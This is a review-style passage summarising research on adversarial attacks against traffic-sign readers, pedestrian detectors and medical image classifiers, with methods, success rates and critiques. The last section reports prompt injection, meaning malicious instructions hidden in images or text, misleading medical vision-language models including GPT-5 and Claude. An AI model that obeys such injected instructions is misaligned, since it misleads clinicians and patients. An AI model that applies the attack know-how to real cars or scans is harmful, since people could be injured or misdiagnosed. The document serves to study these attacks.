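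*Rogue Signs* (2018) reports a test with both a moving car and automatic detection. The car approached printed signs at about 10 mph from 80 feet away. A program looked for sign-like shapes in every fifth frame and passed them to a classifier. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 95.7% of the altered signs that the program detected, which excludes frames in which it found no sign. This shape-based detector is also probably easier for the attacker than YOLO, because a pattern printed inside the sign's outline needn't interfere with detection.

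### Attacks on commercial cars

All of these experiments used networks that researchers had trained or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving, and the attack did not need the network's weights.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 to find out how widely such attacks work. They don't say which four, but they chose them from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

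Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had already hidden real signs from networks other than the one used to make the pattern. One was the sticker researchers' attack on detectors. None of the code was public, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks in consultation with the original researchers. They computed each pattern on two surrogate networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove each car past each altered sign three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

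| Car | Sign | Attacks tested | Attacks that worked | Sign still in memory after 20–60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4 | 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, although both worked in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unseen networks. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never worked here, even though its developers had earlier fooled a commercial car.

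Three runs can miss an attack that works only sometimes, since one with a 30% chance of success would fail all three about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also say their results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car the five brands sold, but they tested one model from each of four.

### Signs the car has already detected

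Wang and colleagues suspect that memory helped the cars resist the attacks. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 always acted as if the sign were still there. Object tracking, by comparison, typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a real sign only once, so an attacker trying to hide it has to succeed throughout the approach. An attacker showing the car a fake sign has to succeed only once. If p₁ to pₘ are the attack's success rates at m successive moments, and the moments are independent, the overall rates are

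hiding a real sign: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

With a success rate of 50% at each of five moments, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to printed stop signs, which they measured outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The first two columns are for attacks computed on the network being tested, and the last two are averages over six other networks.

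| Hiding attack | Same network: average over frames | Same network: with memory | Other networks: average over frames | Other networks: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the sticker researchers' attack) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 lost the most effectiveness because it worked poorly at close range. On the network it was computed for, it hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers detections from earlier frames would almost certainly detect the sign.

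The adjusted figures depend on how long a car must see a sign before storing it. Wang and colleagues know only that one second is enough, so they averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. At 25 mph, their formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 10% if the car needs one second and about 1% if it needs half a second.

Assuming independence probably makes hiding look harder than it is, because the same print in the same light may work either for the whole approach or not at all, and memory would then make no difference.

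The cars' memory of signs also can't explain all the failures. All six attacks on Car 1 failed, although it no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds, and the only car that any attack fooled had a long memory. The surrogates may have been too different from the networks in the cars, which is a common reason that perturbations don't transfer.

The low speed may also have worked against the attacks. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure for safety. The last 50 metres take 22 seconds at that speed but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far more opportunities to detect the sign than they would on an ordinary road.

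The commercial tests didn't include fake signs, which should be the easier attack. With memory included, SIB's calculated success rate against unseen networks is 64.2% for showing a fake stop sign and 12.4% for hiding a real one. Memory also makes hiding easier to defend against, because the defence has to work only once during the approach, whereas a defence against fake signs has to work every time.

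### Light, shadow and reflective patches

More recent attacks try to avoid leaving a visible pattern on the sign. Gupta and Passerone describe several:

- Sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h.
- Shadows cast on a sign can also change its label.
- GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs to put stripes in the camera image. Its developers say people can't see them.
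- Reflective patches stay inconspicuous by day and mislead the sign reader when a car's headlights strike them at night.

Two papers from 2025 continue the work on printed signs. *The Outline of Deception* puts patches along the edges of signs, and *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* uses text-to-image models to alter a sign's appearance.

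Gupta and Passerone's claim that adversarial signs can "easily deceive" the vision systems of autonomous vehicles is too strong for commercial cars, given that 28 of the 30 combinations tested by Wang and colleagues failed. Their survey gives no success rates for the light-based attacks it describes, so it doesn't show whether those would do better.

Extra sensors may not help much. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system has 13 cameras, six radar units and four lidar units, which measure distance with lasers. But in the survey's breakdown of sensor tasks, only cameras read signs. Lidar could help a car confirm that an object is there, but not which speed limit is printed on it.

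An attack that makes a car misread a speed limit of 30 as 80 doesn't hide a sign or create a fake one, so its effect depends on how the car handles conflicting readings of the same sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, when the car first detects the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question for a separate study.

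## Pedestrian detection

A classifier produces one list of scores for a whole picture. A car must also locate each pedestrian, so it uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it, or a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Both produce many outputs for a single person, so an attacker who wants to hide someone has to change nearly all of them.

### Suppressing every box

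YOLOv2, the detector in many of these experiments, divides a 416 by 416 pixel image into a 13 by 13 grid of cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 845 in total. Each box has a position, a size, a score for each class and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object. The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring one and removes those that overlap it heavily.

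In pedestrian detection, the Jacobian has a row for each box's score instead of each class's logit. Several boxes can cover the same person, so if an attack lowers only the highest score, the box with the next highest takes its place. For example, if two boxes cover a person and the attacker controls two pixel values, the Jacobian is a 2×2 matrix, and the attack must lower both scores to hide the person.

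| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Box 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.3 |

The shortest change that brings box 1's score down to the threshold is (−0.15, −0.05). It also raises box 2's score by 0.05, so the detector still finds the person. The change (−0.1, −0.2) brings both scores down to the threshold but is 41% longer.

These constraints have the same form as RisingAttacK's, but attacks on detectors usually follow the gradient of a single number, such as the highest score of any box. That gradient is the Jacobian row of the box that currently scores highest, so the attack switches rows when a different box becomes the highest-scoring one. If the attack minimises the average score instead, each step uses the average of all the boxes' rows.

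### Removing pedestrians with one faint perturbation

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, made a single faint perturbation that removes pedestrians from the output of a segmentation network. They used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 44 cities, and reduced the images to 1,024 by 512 pixels. The network, FCN-8s, assigns each pixel one of 19 classes, so its full Jacobian would have about 10 million rows. The attack avoids computing this Jacobian by averaging a classification loss over all the pixels and finding the gradient of that average, which takes one backward pass per image.

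The attack first constructs a target output in which every pixel the network labelled "person" gets the label of the nearest pixel outside that class, such as road or building, and all other pixels keep their labels. It then takes 60 signed gradient steps, averaging the gradient over 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. No pixel value may change by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale.

Pedestrians occupy a small part of most street scenes, so averaging the loss equally over all pixels mostly rewards the attack for leaving the background unchanged. With this equal weighting, the attack hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues therefore weighted pedestrian pixels by 0.9999 and the others by 0.0001. They also ignored any pixel that already had the desired label with more than 75% confidence, because raising that confidence further could make the other pixels harder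 to change.

The table shows the results on images that the attack had not used.

| Largest change per value (0–255 scale) | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels with the desired label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 87% |

On the training images, a limit of 10 was enough to hide all the pedestrian pixels. Without further adjustment, the same perturbation hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another street-scene dataset, and preserved 79.6% of the background.

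The attack hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels, but the remaining 8% could be scattered specks or a few complete pedestrians, and the study did not test whether a car would brake for them. The attack also changed the predicted class of about one background pixel in seven, and Metzen and colleagues thought a person who looked closely would probably find the patchy result suspicious. Perturbations computed separately for each image hid pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise reports removing pedestrians or cars while completely preserving the other classes. But live video leaves little time to compute a new perturbation for each frame.

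Metzen and colleagues tested transfer with a different perturbation, designed to make the network output the same street scene for every image. On a second network, PSPNet, the perturbation reduced agreement with the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but agreement with the attacker's scene was 9.5%. As with classifiers, causing errors on another network was much easier than controlling them. The attack also requires exact control of the digital image, which someone in the street doesn't have.

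### Printed patches and clothing

A pedestrian can carry a visible pattern instead. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres to hold in front of the body. They pasted it onto people in photographs from INRIA, a pedestrian dataset, while varying its angle, size and brightness. They used gradients to adjust the patch's pixels so that YOLOv2's scores fell. Extra loss terms favoured printable colours and smooth transitions.

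They compared three scores to minimise and used a patch of random noise as a control.

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Minimises the "person" score | 78% |
| Minimises "person" score × objectness | 39% |
| Minimises objectness | 26% |

The first row is 100% by definition, because detections on unaltered images served as the reference. Patches that lowered the "person" score tended to make the detector report another object instead. One patch trained on the product of the "person" and objectness scores resembled a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering objectness alone avoids this because it doesn't favour another class.

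All these figures are for patches pasted into digital images. Thys and colleagues also filmed a printed patch and said it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. The patch had to be near the middle of the body, and it transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them.

Cloth adds another difficulty because it wrinkles as the wearer moves. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and matched the corners of the squares between frames. They used the matched corners to compute how the fabric bends, then optimised a pattern that works under many such bends. They counted a frame as a success if the detector missed the wearer but found a companion in ordinary clothes.

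| Printed T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| The method of Thys and colleagues | 18% | 14% |
| New method without fabric bending | 37% | 26% |
| New method with fabric bending | 57% | 47% |

In digital tests, the new pattern succeeded in 74% of frames on YOLOv2 and 61% on Faster R-CNN. A pattern made for one detector hid the wearer from the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.7, compared with 0.4 for Thys and colleagues. A higher threshold makes hiding easier because the scores don't have to fall as far.

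The T-shirt worked well within 4 metres of the camera and up to 20 degrees from head-on. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera did not capture the pattern clearly. A car at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop even under hard braking, so to cause a collision the T-shirt would have to hide its wearer from the detector at more than 10 metres. Sharper video might extend the range, since Xu and colleagues shrank theirs to 416 by 416 pixels.

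Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses with a pattern that works from any viewing angle. They report that these clothes fooled person detectors in physical tests.

#### Newer detectors

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested patches on detectors including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. They measured mean average precision, which reflects both missed people and false alarms, and counted the detector's output on unaltered images as 100%. The 2019 method of Thys and colleagues, retrained on each new detector, lowered the score to about 16% on both, while the new attack, TriPatch, lowered it to about 7%. An attacker who has a newer detector's weights can therefore still mislead it easily.

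TriPatch minimises the confidence of the "person" boxes, their overlap with the person's true position, and their overlap with one another. Yan and colleagues say that the third term makes high-scoring boxes eliminate one another during non-maximum suppression, but minimising their formula pushes boxes apart, which makes elimination less likely. Even if boxes did eliminate one another, the procedure would still keep the highest-scoring one. The term also multiplies the overlap by the boxes' confidence scores, so it may help by lowering those scores instead.

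The evidence on transfer is harder to interpret, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which detector was used to make each patch and which was used to test it. Under either reading, patches transferred among YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN lowered the score on INRIA to between 12% and 35%. This is a large effect, but the patches were digital. In the measured physical tests, volunteers wore a 24-centimetre patch 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, and a car at 25 mph would cover the longest of those distances in about an eighth of a second.

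### From missed frames to a collision

Cars usually track objects from frame to frame, so a few missed detections may not make a pedestrian disappear. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tracker starts following an object after 4 consecutive detections and drops it after 6 consecutive misses. If a pattern hides a person in 57% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides them for six frames in a row is 0.57⁶, or about 3%. At 95% per frame, the chance is 74%. One tracker from the research literature drops an object only after 40 consecutive misses, which lowers the chance at 95% per frame to 13%.

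In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of tracking in a driving simulator. They measured how often detectors missed altered stop signs at each distance, then randomly removed the same share of detections from the simulated car's input. Five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car stopped correctly in all 150 runs. The attacks worked mostly at long range, and the car detected the sign while it could still brake in time.

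Braking strength also mattered. In a further test of one attack at 35 mph, the car never ran the stop sign when it could brake hard, at 6 m/s². With gentle braking, at 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work from the farthest point at which the detector sees the object to the last point at which the car can still stop. Earlier attacks had used training images that showed the object at all sizes equally often. Wang and colleagues changed these frequencies to match what a car sees as it approaches at constant speed. An object's height in the image is proportional to 1 divided by its distance, so a person who appears 100 pixels tall at 10 metres appears 50 pixels tall at 20 metres and 25 at 40 metres. The car therefore drives 20 metres while the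 person grows from 25 to 50 pixels, but only 10 metres while they grow from 50 to 100. In general, the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s².

The T-shirt attack caused many more simulated accidents than the stop-sign attacks. The table shows how often the car hit the pedestrian in ten runs, first with the original pattern and then with the redesigned one.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
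|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

On YOLOv5, the redesign raised the share of missed frames from 17% to 62% at 10 to 15 metres and from 37% to 75% at 15 to 20 metres, the distances at which a car has to start braking.

The paper gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, which makes the YOLOv2 column hard to interpret. In the stop-sign tests, YOLOv2 could not detect an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, so it may also have missed ordinary pedestrians at those distances. Wang and colleagues added the T-shirt patterns to real videos digitally, so the results don't account for how printing and fabric weaken the attack. But removing frames at random may underestimate the danger, because real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.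 The simulated car had no lidar to check the camera's results, and the attacker had the detector's weights.

#### Patterned clothing in a 2026 driving simulation

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, designed clothing to make a car stop for a sign that isn't there. They altered an image of a red camellia so that a detector would recognise it as a stop sign, printed it on T-shirts, and tested it in the CARLA simulator against a current driving agent. They computed the pattern on YOLOv5, without access to the agent's network.

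A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, because a T-shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. Two people standing still, each wearing half of the flower, also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped completely in up to 50% of runs. The attack works only if the car is moving slowly and the two halves line up from the camera's position.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also describe an earlier attack in CARLA that used patterned clothing to make a driving agent accelerate into a pedestrian. They consider it unrealistic because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car.

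An attack that disturbs the camera image directly may not need to alter every frame. *AD²* (2026) simulates attacks that disturb a camera with sound or electromagnetic signals. In the CARLA driving simulator, altering only some frames significantly degraded the driving of agents that use a single system to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

#### Independent sensors and emergency braking

A printed pattern doesn't change the shape of a body, so lidar or radar could still detect the person. Whether this prevents a collision depends on which sensor the braking system relies on. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) using OpenPilot, driving software that owners can add to more than 300 car models. They simulated it with emergency braking switched off, with emergency braking that relied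 on the attacked camera data, and with emergency braking that used an independent source.

Their emergency brake divides the distance to an obstacle by the car's approach speed. It starts braking when the resulting time, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. A car travelling at 30 mph would start braking 47 metres from a person standing in the road. If an attack made the person seem 15 metres farther away, braking would start at 32 metres, which is still enough room to stop. But if the camera missed the person completely, a brake that relied on it would have no distance to use and would never activate.

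Chen and colleagues concluded that independent sensors are critical for emergency braking. They tested attacks on the detection of lane markings and vehicles ahead, not pedestrians, and inserted the errors directly into the network's output instead of using a patch to cause them. They note that some cars turn off emergency braking when driver assistance is active, which leaves the driver as the last safeguard. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react to a warning or another sign of danger. At 30 mph, the car travels 34 metres in that time and another 15 metres while braking hard to a stop.

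## Medical imaging

A medical scan is saved as a file and passes through hospital networks and archives before a classifier reads it. Anyone who can edit the file can add a faint perturbation directly, as in the digital experiments. The perturbation doesn't have to survive printing, distance and a moving camera, as a pattern on a road sign or a T-shirt does. Clinics also take scans in standard positions and exposures, so the perturbation doesn't have to work from many angles, and the attacker usually has more time to compute it than on the road.

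### Motives and access

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that people inside the US healthcare system have financial reasons to carry out adversarial attacks. Hospitals and doctors often earn more when a diagnosis justifies more treatment, while insurers save money when it justifies less.

In one hypothetical scenario, an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms that it is necessary, and a dermatologist perturbs the photographs so that the classifier always does. In another, an insurer has to cover an eye operation whenever a classifier finds a certain disease, so the insurer perturbs mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so a reviewer would have trouble proving that the resulting diagnosis was wrong.

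These frauds work only if someone acts on the classifier's output without a doctor checking the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first allowed a system to diagnose from images without a clinician in April 2018.

Outsiders may also get access. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Copied images could help an attacker train a surrogate, though an attacker who can copy an image can't necessarily replace it before a classifier reads it. NC State's press release for RisingAttacK suggests another route, in which a hacker installs code on an X-ray machine.

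### Attacks on eye, chest and skin images

Finlayson and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, to detect eye damage from diabetes, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They attacked each of the three classifiers with 20 steps of PGD, computed on either the classifier's own weights or a separately trained ResNet-50.

They also tested visible adversarial patches. As a control, they used ordinary patches made from the images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the target class. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

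| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, own weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, second network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, second network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The PGD perturbations transferred far better than targeted attacks on ImageNet networks, where Liu and colleagues got the chosen label in at most 4% of cases with a single surrogate. One likely reason is that each medical classifier had only two classes, so any error gave the attacker the intended diagnosis. The surrogate also had the same design as the target, which made transfer easier.

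Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a doctor could stick an adversarial patch on the camera lens, which would require no access to the image files. But they added their patches digitally, so they didn't test whether this would work. And anyone who looked at the image would see the patch.

### Whether simpler fraud would work as well

Someone who can alter a patient's image could instead replace it with another patient's. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can be as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could detect the replacement by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones or checking whether it had been submitted before. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it keeps the patient's distinctive features.

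This reply holds only if insurers run such checks. It also doesn't address false billing codes, which some providers already use to claim higher payments. Perturbing an image is worth the trouble mainly when an insurer requires the image as proof and uses software to assess it.

An insurer or hospital willing to add checks could also detect perturbations. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the scanner store a hash of every image it takes, since changing even one pixel would produce a different hash. A patch on the lens would evade this check, and malicious code on the scanner could too, because both can alter the image before the scanner hashes it.

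Finlayson and colleagues call their fraud cases hypothetical, and Bortsova and colleagues also describe possible rather than actual attacks on patients' images. Both groups used public research datasets in their experiments. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a fraudster who altered only borderline images might never be caught.

US rules treat the problem mainly as a general cybersecurity issue. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for an internet-connected medical device have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI lists inputs altered to deceive a model among the threats manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

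### Adding and removing tumours in mammograms

A radiologist who reads the same scan may detect an attack that uses a faint perturbation, because the classifier's diagnosis won't match what the image shows. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested an attack that also changes what the radiologist sees. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The GAN inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and removed it from mammograms of women with cancer.

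Before the attack, the classifier correctly identified 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 normal ones. After the images were altered, it labelled 42 of those 44 cancer images normal and 209 of those 319 normal images cancerous. The attack therefore changed 69.1% of the correct classifications. The classifier missed 40% of the cancers even without an attack, so its tendency to classify images as normal may partly explain why removing tumours worked so well.

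These results aren't directly comparable with those for faint perturbations, because an adversarial example usually leaves the correct answer unchanged. If someone draws a convincing tumour into an image, a classifier that reports cancer may be classifying the altered image correctly.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They later studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, then repeated the test on new images. The table shows how many altered images they identified and how many real images they failed to recognise as real.

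| Experience | Altered images identified, before / after training | Real images not recognised, before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% / 30% | 6% / 15% |
| 13 years | 51% / 65% | 35% / 51% |
| 12 years | 35% / 51% | 0% / 3% |
| 7 years | 71% / 70% | 6% / 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% / 27% | 39% / 35% |

The range of 29% to 71% leaves out false alarms, which varied widely. The specialist with seven years' experience could clearly tell the two kinds of image apart. The least experienced one identified 44% of the altered images but failed to recognise 39% of the real ones, which is little better than guessing. The training clearly helped only the specialist with 12 years' experience.

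Detection could be harder in a clinic, where nobody asks radiologists whether an image is real, but they would have the patient's history and earlier scans. The study didn't include a diagnosis task, so it doesn't show how often the altered tissue would have misled a radiologist. The GAN worked on images with less than a third of the original pixels, and altering a full-resolution mammogram convincingly might be harder.

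Bortsova and colleagues consider faint perturbations a more likely threat than GAN-generated images because GANs are hard to train, need large datasets and can produce unrealistic images. But Zhou and colleagues show that a GAN can produce mammograms that deceive some specialists. A GAN can also keep most of the patient's own image, so the identity checks Finlayson and colleagues describe might not catch the altered image.

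### What the attacker has to know about the model

An attacker who can alter images but can't inspect or query the classifier has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. Bortsova and colleagues tested which similarities between surrogate and target matter most. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks to detect diabetic eye damage, diseases in chest X-rays, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random ones.

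They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single disease, this is the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means every diseased image scores below every healthy one.

The perturbations changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. The researchers could see them faintly in X-rays but hardly at all in the other images. The same changes scattered at random over the image lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01.

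| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ImageNet start | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both ImageNet, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both random, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both ImageNet, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet target, random surrogate, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

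On eye images, attacks transferred better when the surrogate model shared the target's ImageNet pretraining than when it shared the target's architecture. Attacks from an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate with a different architecture reduced the target's AUC to 0.24, while those from a randomly initialized surrogate with the same architecture left it at 0.80.

When the attacker's network and the target network were both pretrained on ImageNet, attacks transferred more easily on eye and chest images but less easily on lymph-node images. Bortsova and colleagues point out that pretraining also improved performance on unaltered images most for eye images and not at all for lymph-node images. They suggest that networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet when it helps with the medical task, which makes the networks more alike. Three tasks are too few to establish this pattern.

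Training the surrogate on different patients from the target also weakened the attack. When the two networks had the same design and random starting weights, the target's AUC on attacked eye images was 0.44 if they were trained on the same patients and 0.56 if on different ones. It rose to 0.75 if the surrogate also had only half as many images. All the data came from the same collection, so a surrogate trained on images from another hospital might be even less effective.

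However, keeping training data private doesn't protect a model by itself. Bortsova and colleagues trained a classifier for eye images on only about 3,900 images, starting from ImageNet weights. Adversarial images made with a surrogate that had the same architecture and starting weights, but was trained on none of those images, reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13.

Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise companies to consider avoiding standard designs and ImageNet weights, and to keep details of the design and training data secret. Giving up ImageNet weights can make diagnosis much less reliable for every patient. The small eye classifier had an AUC of only 0.61 when it started from random weights. They accept that whether the protection against a possible attacker justifies such a loss depends on the system, and recommend the change only if performance doesn't fall significantly.

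### Tissue slides and the choice of network

Changing the type of network may have fewer drawbacks. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) to distinguish three types of kidney cancer in microscope images. Without an attack, the two networks performed nearly the same, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.958. The researchers also tested BiT, a larger convolutional network pretrained on more images.

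The table shows how often PGD changed the prediction when the attacker had the network's weights.

| Largest change (ε) | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 33.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |

PGD succeeded 3.5 to 6.5 times less often on the ViT in the first three rows, a smaller advantage than the "orders of magnitude" the abstract claims for transformers. The ViT had smaller gradients, so a faint change to the image moved its outputs less. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was also less successful on the ViT at these sizes, so misleading gradients alone don't explain the advantage.

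At ε = 0.1, the advantage almost disappears. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give this result little weight because they put 0.1 at the threshold of human perception. But the one doctor who judged their images had detection thresholds of 0.13 for perturbations made on the ViT and 0.19 for those made on the ResNet. These thresholds suggest that an attacker using ε = 0.1 would probably go unnoticed, although one observer and three images are weak evidence.

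The smallest perturbations may also be unusable. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is 0.38 of a step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the image would round it away. The original mammograms in the study by Zhou and colleagues had 16 bits per pixel, enough to store changes this small, but microscope slides usually have only 8 bits per colour. The experiment doesn't show how the networks compare between 0.0015 and 0.1, the range that matters most to someone editing a slide.

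Many newer pathology systems use a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from huge numbers of tissue images, so a developer only has to train a small classifier on those features. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed a universal perturbation on one such model, a transformer called UNI2-h. Like Khrulkov and Oseledets, they disrupted the model's internal features instead of aiming for a particular label.

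The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy on nine tissue types from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to random guessing. It also worked on six foundation models that were not used to make it. Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5%, and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%. On another dataset, the same pattern reduced the accuracy of KimiaNet, a convolutional network, from 92.8% to 46.9%.

Using a transformer therefore doesn't protect a system from perturbations this large. The pattern changed pixel values by up to 20/255, about 50 times the 0.0015 at which the ViT had done well.

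These figures are for small patches of tissue, while a diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide. Wang and colleagues also attacked SlideChat, a vision-language model that answers questions about whole slides. They used a pattern computed on the network that SlideChat uses to process patches. Its accuracy on questions about oestrogen receptors, which help determine breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Across all questions, accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage accumulates across a slide, but the small overall drop is weak support for that.

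### Models that read both images and text

Other vision-language models can answer a doctor's questions about many kinds of scan. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeMed-R1* that PGD reduced the accuracy of models retrained on medical questions from 95% to about 25%.

*Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) used images of 18 confirmed malignant lesions to compare two attacks that don't need the target model's weights. One added perturbations computed on other models. The other, prompt injection, hid malicious instructions in the text prompt or the image.

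| Model | Transferred perturbation | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (a medical model) | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 57% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 48% |

Perturbations computed with MedGemma's own weights succeeded more than 80% of the time. The test used only 18 images, so small differences between models mean little, but prompt injection was far more successful on both Claude models.

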